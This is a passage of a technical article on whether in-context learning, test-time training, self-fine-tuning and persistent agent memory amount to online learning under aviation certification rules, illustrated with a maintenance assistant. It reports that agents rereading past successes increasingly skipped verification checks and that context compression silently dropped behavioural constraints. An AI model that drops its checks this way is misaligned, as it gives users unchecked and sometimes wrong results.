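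Researchers agree that in-context learning happens but disagree on whether it is really learning. Some newer designs change their weights as they process input, which makes the question harder to answer.

### From ten examples to thousands

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, demonstrated the effect on a large scale with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. They put worked examples in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit. Brown and colleagues described training as an outer loop, in which the model picks up general skills, and reading a prompt as an inner loop, in which it applies them to a specific task. In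 a footnote, they left open whether the model learns new tasks in the inner loop or only recognises patterns from its training.

Context windows have since grown large enough to hold an entire small training set. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 that reads 80,000 tokens. Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 1,000 raised its accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across five classification tasks, and by as much as 50.8. With small sets of examples, prompting generally did better than LoRA, a form of fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) that uses fewer computing resources. Full fine-tuning usually overtook prompting, but only with far more examples than would fit in the prompt.

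The order of the examples can greatly affect accuracy. Bertsch and colleagues found that random reshuffling mattered less as the number of examples grew, but when they sorted 1,169 examples by label, accuracy fell by 25.7 points. A maintenance notebook in date order could easily contain runs of similar examples, for instance if a cold week brings many similar faults.

In the same experiments, accuracy hardly changed when the researchers let each example interact only with its neighbours, as long as the final question could still draw on all of them. They concluded that, given a long prompt, the model mostly picks out the relevant examples rather than working out a general rule from the whole set. If so, it behaves rather like the nearest-neighbour classifier, in which one stored case can change many answers.

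More examples do not always help. *Refract ICL* (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro did not improve on every dataset when given up to 2,000 random examples. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) separated tasks solvable by finding similar examples from tasks that require understanding all of the examples. The best of the 12 models they tested sustained performance up to 64,000 tokens on the first type, but many models' performance on the second type dropped sharply by the time the context reached 16,000 tokens.

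These models are now two or more years old, and developers have moved on to harder uses. In *RoboICL* (2026), a frozen GPT-6 Astra controls robots using demonstrations and a record of what its earlier actions achieved, both held in its context. This approach outperformed the other methods compared on two of four groups of simulated tasks, and it also worked on three tasks with real robots. An engineer watching such a robot improve during an afternoon would probably say it was learning, even though the model's parameters stayed fixed.

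### Gradient descent inside a frozen network

According to one account, a model reading examples carries out something like its own training. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, uses an operation called attention to combine information from different parts of its context. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved that a simplified attention layer can reproduce the result of one gradient descent step without changing any weights.

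The proof starts with a small linear model, y = Wx, and N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). Its squared error is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

One gradient step from the starting weights W₀, with step size η, changes them by

ΔW = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − W₀xᵢ) xᵢᵀ

Each example contributes its current error multiplied by its input. After this step, the prediction for a new input x_q is

(W₀ + ΔW) x_q = W₀x_q + (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − W₀xᵢ)(xᵢᵀx_q)

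In an attention layer, each item in the context has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the current question has a query q. The layer measures how well the query matches each key and adds up the values in proportion. Standard attention passes the matches through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive shares that sum to one. Linear attention leaves this out, so its output is simply

Σ vᵢ (kᵢᵀq)

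If the key is xᵢ, the query is x_q and the value is (η/N)(yᵢ − W₀xᵢ), the attention output equals the sum in the prediction above. (The original construction uses the opposite sign and reverses it at the end.) The layer computes what the small model would predict after training on the examples, but its own weights, which contain W₀ and η, do not change.

If the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the starting weight W₀ is 0 and η is 0.4, then for the query 3 the attention layer computes 0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6, which is correct for a rule that doubles its input. But the step size is part of the frozen weights, and it suits inputs of this size. With the examples 2 → 4 and 4 → 8, which follow the same rule, the layer outputs 24 for the same query instead of 6.

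The researchers then trained such layers on thousands of random regression problems, and the layers learned this solution on their own. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a blend of the two performed equally well. The trained layer also got worse in the same way as gradient descent when inputs fell outside the training range. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like an improved version of it. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) strengthens the theory for one layer of linear attention.

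These results show that a frozen network can run a learning algorithm. The evidence is much weaker for large language models, which use softmax attention and read language instead of pairs of numbers. Von Oswald and colleagues found a looser match with softmax attention, limited their findings to small transformers and simple regression, and expected them to explain only part of a complex process.

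But if the account is even partly right, an approved model may already contain the update rule that worries certifiers in online learning. Testing the model on isolated questions would hardly exercise that rule. To test it, an applicant would have to give the model sets of examples, including sets outside the range that training had tuned the rule for.

### Recognising a familiar task

On another account, the model uses the examples to identify the task from among those it already knows. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use a prompt that gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Biographies in its training data often mention a nationality and then an occupation, so "a physicist" would also have been a sensible continuation, but the examples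 indicate that the sentence should give a nationality.

For a finite set of possible tasks, the model's answer is a weighted average:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The second factor is the probability of each task given the examples. Suppose occupation starts out a thousand times more likely than nationality, and each example is four times more likely under nationality than under occupation. After five examples the odds are about even, since 4⁵ is 1,024. After ten, nationality is about a thousand times more likely, and the model's answer has switched without any change to its weights.

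Xie and colleagues proved that this selection works in the limit of many examples, under certain conditions. The most important is that the right task must be among those covered in training. They also trained small networks on artificial text with this structure and saw in-context learning appear, but it did not appear when they removed the hidden tasks from the data. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. In their setting, in-context learning has more to do with identifying a task than with learning it.

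The most striking evidence for recognition comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which tested six language models, each used in two ways, on 26 datasets with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the examples' correct labels with random ones usually lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points, leaving it well above the level with no examples. Other changes lowered it more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated text lost 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lost 5 to 16 points in the more usual way of running the models. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, what answers are possible and how to format them.

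If the assistant worked like this, eleven notes that blame a valve would show it what a diagnosis looks like and which parts can fail, but would hardly affect which part it put first. However, even in 2022 there were exceptions, such as GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, which lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

Later work contradicts the stronger reading of the random-label test. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models learn the relationship between inputs and labels from a prompt, though not as a conventional learning algorithm would. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models of 2 to 235 billion parameters with up to 32 examples. According to the title, examples can help a model that reads images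 and text overcome expectations from its training. An applicant should therefore assume that the content of the notes matters as well as their format.

Even if in-context learning were only task recognition, testing would still be necessary. Engineers can analyse every entry in a flight computer's lookup table, but nobody has a list of the tasks a large language model can recognise, let alone an analysis of how it performs each one.

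### Learning, with limits

A more recent experiment set out to exclude prior knowledge as far as possible. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), the definition of learning comes from computational learning theory. A learner must satisfy

P(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

on new cases, even if they come from a different distribution than the examples. This resembles the generalisation bound that EASA asks for, but it is stricter, because EASA's bound assumes that development and operation share a distribution. Textbook versions of the theory usually make the same assumption. By this definition, de Wynter argues, in-context learning can qualify as learning in principle, and how well a given model does it is a matter for experiment.

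The experiment used nine artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even number of zeros, or whether a route leads out of a maze. Most of the data consisted of arbitrary symbols, so knowledge of English was little help. Each of four models made 1.89 million predictions, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. De Wynter mislabelled 5% of the cases to expose memorisation, so a model that had learned the rule could score at most 95%.

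Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples and peaked at 50 to 100, many more than the handful people often associate with in-context learning. Accuracy differed widely between tasks, with a best average of 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string, 63% for the maze and 16% for calculating the balance in a vending machine. Averaged over prompts, the models did worse than simple methods such as decision trees and nearest neighbours on about half of the tasks where they were compared. Accuracy also fell as the test cases moved away from the examples, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but not a robust form of it.

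In some prompts, de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words. Accuracy started low but roughly caught up as examples accumulated. This is a concern for an airline that relies on approved standing instructions to control its assistant, because accumulating notes could outweigh them. However, the experiment measured accuracy on puzzles, not the effect of long contexts on safety behaviour.

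*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly tested models on simple artificial languages that they could not have seen before. The models predicted the next symbol less accurately than n-gram models, which only count how often each symbol has followed the previous few.

De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5, all from 2023 or 2024, so these scores should not be read as the limits of current systems. The study excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. De Wynter expected them to do better but still struggle when conditions change.

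*CL-bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether models can learn specialist knowledge from a supplied document and apply it. When it appeared in February 2026, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of its 1,899 tasks. In July, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reported that twelve methods for handling the context gave limited gains over supplying the whole document. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 with much stronger models, so the 23.7% score is also dated and probably far too low for today's best systems. The variation between tasks is more likely than the score to have lasted, and it means that good adaptation on one kind of fault is weak evidence of good adaptation on another.

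### The same computation written as a change of weights

The three accounts agree that the weights stay fixed, but one can also describe the same computation as if they had changed. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a context has exactly the same effect on a transformer block as a certain change to the block's weights would have without the context.

The idea needs only a few lines of algebra. In a transformer block, attention passes a vector to an ordinary layer, which multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Call this vector a when the model sees the question alone. With the notes in the context, attention delivers a + d, where d is the shift that the notes cause. Now look for a change ΔW that gives the same result from a alone:

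W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a

The two sides are equal if ΔW a = W d. One solution is

ΔW = W d aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because aᵀa equals ‖a‖², the squared length of a, and so ΔW a = W d (aᵀa) / ‖a‖² = W d. The formula works whenever a is not zero. Many other matrices would also satisfy the condition, but this is the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries. It has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same vector.

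Take W = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first number in a vector and keeps the second, with a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). With the context, the layer computes W(1, 1) = (2, 1). The formula gives

ΔW = [0 0; 1 0] and W + ΔW = [2 0; 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying the new matrix by a = (1, 0) gives (2, 1) again.

The identity does not show that every prompt retrains the model, or that in-context learning therefore meets EASA's definition of online learning. It holds for any shift d, whether the context contains good examples or nonsense, and even for a network with random weights that has never learned anything. One can rewrite any change in the input to a fixed matrix in this way, including a new reading in a conventional flight computer, so counting this as learning would make almost every computer on an aircraft a learning system.

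The change also depends on the question. If W and d stay the same but the next question produces a′ = (0, 1), the layer with the context computes W(0, 2) = (0, 2). The earlier matrix W + ΔW gives (0, 1) instead, so the new question requires a different change, [0 0; 0 1]. Unlike training, which produces one set of weights for all later questions, this formula produces a new set for each question, and the computer never calculates or stores any of them.

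Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit and point out that any sequence of additive changes can be written as gradient descent with a suitable error function. Their stronger evidence comes from experiments on small transformers trained for linear regression. The implicit changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples, and the two reduced the error similarly. They also looked for a single fixed change that could replace the context across many questions. It worked better on questions outside the set used to compute it as that set grew to 100 questions.

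This is closer to what people mean by learning, because one lasting change would carry over to new cases. If someone showed the same for a large model reading maintenance notes, the notes would be equivalent to a modest retraining, and the applicant could hardly treat them as ordinary input. Nobody has shown that yet. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the identity to every position in the text, to later blocks and to a common normalisation step, but it too tests the identity only on simple regression.

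### Layers that train while they read

Some architectures explicitly make the weight changes that are only implicit in an ordinary transformer. A model that reads text in order needs some internal state to carry forward what it has read. *Decision Titan* (2026) compares three forms of this state: a fixed-size vector in a classic recurrent network, a growing list of keys and values in attention, and the weights of a small network inside the model in test-time training. The model trains these weights, called fast weights, on the text as it reads.

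*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) developed the approach for language models. The layer treats each new piece of text as a training example. It takes a gradient step on an error that needs no human labels, then uses the updated weights to produce its output. *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) applies such layers to video and explains that they train a different sequence of weights for every input, even after release.

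The simplest version stores associations in a matrix S. When a key k arrives with a value v, the update, as *Federated Nested Learning* (2026) derives it, is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + η (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀ

The bracket is the difference between the value that arrives with a key and the value the matrix currently returns for that key. Suppose S starts at zero, η is 0.5, and the key (1, 0) arrives with the value 8. The matrix then returns 4 for that key. If the same pair arrives a second time it returns 6, and after a third time 7. Unlike Dherin's implicit update, the computer actually performs these steps, and the updated matrix affects how it processes all later input.

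Without the error correction and with a step size of 1, the update makes S the sum of all vₜkₜᵀ, and multiplying S by a query gives exactly the output of linear attention. An engineer can therefore store the same information as a list of keys and values, which looks like data, or as a matrix, which looks like weights. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* defines a learner's state as whatever it stores internally, which covers both. By contrast, a definition of online learning that refers to parameters could cover one of two programs with identical outputs but not the other.

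Titans, an architecture that Ali Behrouz and colleagues presented in 2024, combines attention with this kind of trainable memory. In a small reimplementation, *Titans Revisited* (2025), the memory helped the model retain information when the input had to be split into chunks. But when the rest of the network was frozen, updating the memory alone was not enough for meaningful learning at test time. This is one limited replication, but it suggests that an inspector who checks only whether weights change could infer learning where little has occurred. The inspector could also miss learning, since GPT-3 improved at tasks while its weights stayed fixed.

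*Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea by treating a model as a set of nested learning processes, each updating at its own rate. It defines in-context learning broadly, as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context, whatever its architecture. On this view, fast weights and ordinary weights differ mainly in how often they change. This view helps in designing models, but a certifier still has to decide which rates of change an approval permits.

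### Models that fine-tune themselves

A more direct approach is to let a model retrain its main weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL that does this. Given new information, the model writes a "self-edit", which may restate the information in a form that is easier to learn from and may also specify training settings. Software then fine-tunes the model on that text, which changes its weights permanently. The researchers trained the model to write good self-edits through reinforcement learning, using the updated model's performance as the reward.

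For the troubleshooting assistant, this would mean turning the eleven notes into practice questions about overheat warnings and training on them overnight. Deleting the notes the next morning would not undo the change.

A self-edit could in principle be any program that modifies the system, but *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that SEAL restricts it to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. An applicant could test this procedure, as the manufacturer of an adaptive flight controller might test its update rule. The training data would be much harder to bound, because the model writes it in free text.

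### Which systems meet the definition, and whether a reset matters

The table applies EASA's 2024 definition of online learning, which depends on continuous updating of parameters, to these designs.

| Design | What changes in use | Lasts beyond the session? | Online learning under the 2024 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model with examples in its context | The text and the stored keys and values | No | No |
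| Test-time training, reset after each session | Fast weights | No | Yes, if fast weights count as parameters |
| Test-time training without a reset | Fast weights | Yes | Yes, on the same condition, which is harder to dispute here |
| SEAL-style fine-tuning in service | The model's main weights | Yes | Arguably not, if it trains in occasional batches, but the model is not frozen |

A test-time training layer updates its weights every few words and may lose all of those updates an hour later. Because the definition includes the word "continuously", the layer still fits it better than a system that retrains itself once a week and keeps the changes permanently.

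The applicant's best defence of a test-time training layer is that fast weights are a temporary state and not parameters. *ParaTTT* (2026) makes the distinction explicit in its design:

Wₜ = W₀ + ΔWₜ

Ordinary training sets W₀ before release. ΔWₜ starts at zero for every new sequence and changes as the model reads. The developer could freeze W₀ and the rules for updating ΔWₜ, and describe the model as a fixed function of everything it has read in the session. Apart from deliberate randomness, the same sequence would always produce the same output. This is also true of the navigation filter, which regulators already accept.

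An inspector could reply that a test-time training layer needs the gradient calculations that developers normally remove before installation. On a literal reading, the small network's weights are parameters, and operational data change them. This seems to be the better reading of the text, but the comparison with the filter describes the risk more accurately, provided that the weights are actually reset.

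The definition does not mention a reset, but a reset makes a large difference to the evidence. If every session starts from the approved state, copies of the system cannot drift apart over months, an error that one mechanic introduces disappears when the session ends, and engineers can test whole sessions as inputs. Without a reset, they would have to consider every history the system could accumulate over its working life. In terms of the four questions about stored changes, a reset limits how long a change persists, but the change can still affect other cases during the session, and nobody has checked it beforehand.

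A reset also has to clear all the state that the model carries forward. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), that state includes fast weights, running totals, the optimiser's buffers and attention caches. If the software cleared the fast weights but left the optimiser's buffers, traces of one session could influence how the model learned in the next.

Gradual forgetting is a weaker safeguard. *ParaTTT* multiplies ΔWₜ by a factor αₜ at each token. If the factor were always 0.99, about 37% of a change would remain after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. But unlike the navigation filter's gain, which is fixed in advance, the factor depends on the token, so the text affects how long a change lasts. The factor can be as high as 1, at which nothing fades.

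The length of a session also matters. A window of 80,000 tokens holds 400 notes of 200 tokens each, and an agent that keeps one session open for weeks rarely resets. It may read as many examples as a small training set contains, and in experiments by Bertsch and colleagues, that many examples changed accuracy by tens of percentage points. An approval that relies on a reset would have to state a maximum session length and include tests near that limit. It would also have to cover anything the agent saves before the session ends, because reading it back at the start of the next session would undo much of the reset.

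## Retrieval and persistent memory

The saved text that an agent reads in a new session may come from a retrieval library, persistent memory or both. People write the documents in a retrieval library, such as maintenance manuals, and someone normally decides which to include. The agent writes its persistent memory itself, from experience. The model reads both as ordinary text, so a certifier can't distinguish them by examining the model.

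### How retrieval works

Reading every manual before each answer would be slow and expensive, so the scaffold selects a few passages. The software company Nagarro built such an assistant for Germany's largest airline. It uses official technical manuals to answer engineers' questions about aircraft faults in four steps.

1. Split. Software extracts the text of each document and cuts it into passages. In Nagarro's system, administrators upload the manuals and an automatic pipeline does the rest. It matters where the cuts fall, because a cut in the wrong place can separate a warning from the procedure it applies to.

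2. Index. The software prepares the passages for searching. A keyword index records which words occur where. An embedding model instead turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Nagarro uses embeddings.

3. Search. The software turns the question into the same form and ranks the passages against it. With embeddings, it can multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. If the question is (0.8, 0.2), a passage on air valves at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.74 and one on cabin lighting at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.26. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

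4. Insert. The scaffold copies the best few passages into the context next to the question, and the model writes its answer.

A retrieved passage can be on the right subject and still not be useful. *Memento-Skills*, whose agent retrieves stored procedures called skills, compared three search methods on 140 test queries. The right skill ranked first 32% of the time with a keyword method, 54% with a standard embedding model, and 60% with an embedding model trained to predict which skill would work. That last model ranked the right skill in its top ten 90% of the time.

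When a manufacturer revises a manual, the airline replaces the file and the assistant's answers change. By the four questions for stored changes, this isn't learning, because the new text comes from outside the system's own operation, as a new navigation database does. The airline would still have to control the search settings, because a different way of splitting documents into passages, or a new embedding model, can change what the language model reads even if every document stays the same.

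### The memory loop

Persistent memory uses the same kind of search, but the agent supplies the text. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe a typical loop in *Learning on the Job*. They work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested.

1. Act. The agent works on a task and searches its memory when it decides to.

2. Judge the outcome. After the task, feedback arrives. It may be a bare verdict, such as a customer confirming that the problem is solved, or a correction that gives the right answer.

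3. Write a note. The same model reviews the conversation together with the feedback and writes one rule of the form "when this happens, do that". If it failed and received no correction, it may only record what to avoid. The software discards notes that the agent tries to write in the middle of a task, since the agent may be confidently wrong at that point.

4. Consolidate. Background software rejects malicious or worthless notes, merges duplicates, removes old entries and reconciles conflicts. It also writes new notes that generalise over groups of related ones, so the store can contain a rule that no single task produced.

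5. Retrieve later. A search ranks notes by relevance and by a trust score, which depends partly on the agent's own reports of whether a note helped.

The second step would probably be the weakest for the troubleshooting assistant. An intermittent overheat warning may stay off for weeks after a mechanic replaces a valve that was working. The verdict would be "solved", and the assistant would write a rule that favours replacing the valve. Consolidation adds another difficulty because it can run when nobody is using the system, so the assistant could give different advice on Tuesday than on Monday without a repair in between.

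### Stores with more than one author

Suppose the airline lets the assistant file a report after each repair in the same library as the manuals. The search ranks reports and manuals together, and a report in mechanics' everyday language may match a mechanic's question better than the manual does. Over a few months, the assistant's reports could displace the manufacturer's text from the few passages that the model reads, even though the manuals are still in the library. Tablan and colleagues search policy documents and memories separately, and instruct the agent to follow the documents if the two conflict. This probably helps, but it depends on the model following the instruction.

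The agent in *Memento-Skills* started with five basic skills. After it practiced on a set of academic questions, its library held 235 skills, nearly all of which it had created itself.

Even a library written entirely by people can contain records that come from the system's own operation. An airline could reasonably add mechanics' work orders, which record what they did, to the library. If the mechanics had replaced valves on the assistant's advice, those records would result from the system's operation, even though a person wrote them. A certifier should therefore ask what led to an entry as well as who typed it.

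### A changing policy with fixed weights

*Memento-Skills* states formally how an agent can change while its model doesn't. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action a in a situation s. With a memory Mₜ, the policy is

π(a | s, Mₜ) = Σ μ(c | s, Mₜ) × p(a | s, c)

The sum runs over the items c in the memory. μ is the probability that the agent retrieves item c, and p is the probability that the frozen model chooses a after reading it.

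Suppose the assistant starts in January with one note, which recommends checking the sensor. The model puts the valve first 10% of the time after reading this note, and would do so 90% of the time after reading a note about a faulty valve. The policy therefore puts the valve first with probability 0.1 in January. By July the search returns a valve note 80% of the time and the sensor note otherwise, so the probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The model's responses to the two notes have not changed since January.

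To analyse such an agent mathematically, the paper has to treat the memory as part of the agent's state, because predicting what the agent will do next takes both the situation and the memory. This makes it harder for an applicant to describe the memory as an outside database.

The paper also relies on a theorem that, with bounded rewards, a version of this process converges to the best retrieval policy. "Best" here means the policy that earns the most reward, and the theorem gives no assurance about the agent's behaviour on the way there. A related result limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible performance:

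gap ≤ 2R / (1 − γ)² × (ε + δ)

R is the largest reward and γ sets how much later rewards count. ε is the model's error when it applies stored experience to a new case, and δ is the retrieval error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the multiplier is 200, while the total reward can't exceed 10. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the two errors add up to less than 0.05. The paper's 40% miss rate for the top-ranked skill is not the same measure as δ, but it suggests that retrieval is still well short of the accuracy needed for a useful guarantee.

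### How much memory improves performance

Tablan and colleagues tested their loop on a simulated bank's customer service. The agent had to find the rules by searching about 700 policy documents, and it passed a task only if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. It attempted each of the 97 tasks four times, with a different conversation each time. The version without memory could also search the documents, so any gain from memory was in addition to what ordinary retrieval provided.

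The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Memory available | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Its own notes, written from verdicts only | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Its own notes, written from corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| The other model's finished notes | 28.9% | 31.4% |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it never solved without memory. With verdicts alone it solved 5 of them.

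The agent saw every task four times, which raises the objection that it was simply storing the answers. Tablan and colleagues reasonably reply that the notes are rules about situations, that the agent still has to recognise when one applies, and that a different model can use them. But the notes helped very little on tasks other than the ones that produced them. The agents went through all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so late in the first pass the memory already held lessons from most of the other tasks. Success on that pass was still about the same as without memory. The gains came when tasks were repeated, and faults in a fleet also recur.

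A learned solution didn't always last. After Mistral Large solved a task using notes written from corrections, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time. With notes written from verdicts, which covered fewer tasks, the figure was 88%. Each condition ran only once, and the feedback was always correct, which a maintenance department couldn't guarantee.

*Memento-Skills* tested carry-over to new questions more directly, using Gemini 3.1 Flash. It compared the full system with a version that retrieved skills but never revised them or created new ones. On 342 unseen questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote across eight academic subjects, the full system scored 38.7% and the reduced one 17.9%. On 65 unseen questions from GAIA, a varied set of tasks for general assistants, the scores were 66.0% and 52.3%, a difference of about nine questions. *Memento-Skills*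 found that most skills from GAIA practice were never used in the test because no question was similar enough, while on Humanity's Last Exam a skill from one biology question often helped with another. A stored change therefore affects more of the later work when that work resembles earlier work, and an airline that flies one type of aircraft should expect it to affect quite a lot.

### Memory compared with weight updates

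Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. In each environment, the tasks arrived one after another, and the researchers scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task. Unlike the bank test, this method measures only what earlier tasks contributed to later ones.

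One version of the agent kept its weights frozen and reread its past attempts, with their results, in its context. It saved whole attempts instead of written notes, so no summarising step could introduce errors. Another version learned through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that scored above their group's average. GRPO changed a small set of added weights, which the agent kept from task to task.

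The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five task orders. The last two rows use the rereading method that did best overall, which saved only successful attempts.

| Version | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weight updates only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
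| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Changing the weights added about 8 points and changing the context added about 21, so a rule that only freezes weights would still have allowed the larger gain.

The result may not hold in other settings. The model was small, and each environment had only 21 to 44 tasks. In the database environment, which had the most tasks, weight updates did slightly better than context, so they might catch up over a longer run. Mirtaheri and colleagues also mention another team's comparison, on an adversarial instruction-following task, in which weight updates did better. But a second way of updating the weights, in which the model learned from a copy of itself that had seen extra information, left the mean at 27.1%, slightly lower than with no adaptation.

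What the agent saved also affected its score. In the app environment, frozen agents that kept only successful attempts scored about 78%, while those that also kept failed ones scored 63% to 67%. In the code repository, agents that also kept failures did slightly better. An applicant who specified the model, the scaffold and the size of the memory, but not the rule for what goes into it, would have omitted a factor that changed scores by more than ten points in one environment.

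### How memory goes wrong

The most familiar problem is a note that used to be true. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, points out that an old record can override fresh evidence because nothing marks it as expired. An old summary may rank higher in a search than newer facts. If the manufacturer redesigned the valve in June, the assistant's eleven notes would still match an overheat warning in July, and each would still be an accurate record of a past repair.

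Developers of consumer assistants have met the same problem. In June 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's list of saved memories with a background process it calls dreaming. The technology site Thurrott quoted the company as saying that the old system "often became stale and relied on users to manually manage updates", and that memories could contradict one another. OpenAI's example is a note about a birthday party next Saturday, which is out of date by Sunday. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the company measured long-term accuracy at 52.2% in 2025 and 75.1% in 2026. Despite this large improvement, an error rate of one in four would be far too high for maintenance advice.

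Consolidation can also destroy information. Tablan and colleagues cite an experiment by Zahn and Chana in which compressing an agent's context lost 60% of the facts and dropped some constraints on its behaviour without warning. Ding and colleagues add that a summary can lose the one identifier or date that a later action needs and still score well on tests of general recall. For example, consolidation might shorten "the valve fails on aircraft with this part number" to "the valve fails", which would then apply to the whole fleet, much as one stored case moved the boundary of the nearest-neighbour classifier.

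Similar notes can also interfere with each other. A search about one warning may retrieve a rule written for a similar one, especially if the rule is broadly worded. In the bank test, Mistral Large solved 13 tasks at least once without memory and still solved 10 or 11 of them with it. Tablan and colleagues attribute the losses to chance, which is plausible with so few tasks, but they accept that a rule general enough to help another model can also be applied in the wrong case.

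Rereading past successes can make an agent skip checks. In the database environment, Mirtaheri and colleagues found that the frozen agent with past attempts in its context increasingly submitted its answer without running any test queries. It submitted more right answers than the agent without adaptation, but also more wrong ones. A better average score can therefore hide a loss of caution, which matters more in a workshop than in a benchmark. In the app environment, when the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people, it once asked three roommates for $31.25 each instead of $29.75 and finished without reading the requests back. Adding weight updates restored many of the checks. On the bill task, the share of attempts that inspected the final result rose from 6% to 44%, and successes rose from 10 out of 16 to all 16. Other experiments study how memory changes safety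 behaviour in general.

### Memory written by a different model

In the bank test, notes written by one model helped another. Mistral Large did better with Claude's notes than with its own. The comparison slightly favours Claude's notes, since they were complete from the start while Mistral's memory began empty. But even on its fourth attempt, Mistral Large solved only 24% of the tasks with its own notes, compared with 29% overall with Claude's. Claude also gained about 7 points from the notes of a model that scored a quarter as well as it did. Both models were working on the same 97 tasks that had produced the notes, so the results show transfer between models but do not show transfer to new kinds of work.

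Other evidence is less favourable. MemCollab, a study that Tablan and colleagues cite, found that giving one model's memory to another without adjustment can make the second model perform worse than it would with no memory. The notes contain the first model's habits and shortcuts as well as facts about the task, and a shortcut that suits one model may mislead another. The results probably differ because Tablan and colleagues forced their notes into a strict format and based them on verified corrections, safeguards that free-form notes lack.

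An airline can't treat the model and the notebook as independent parts. If the provider replaces the language model, the new one will read a year of notes that the old one wrote. An applicant who tested the new model with an empty notebook and the old model with a full one would not have tested the new model with the old model's notes, which is the combination mechanics would use.

### What current assistants remember

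Persistent memory is now a normal feature of consumer products. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for individual users of Claude, including those on the free plan. It is also on by default for members of most organisations created since 31 October 2026, while members of older organisations have to turn it on. During a conversation, Claude saves topics such as the user's role, projects and preferred way of working, which it can use in later conversations. By default, it doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health or religion. Users can read, edit and delete each topic, but deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories that came from it.

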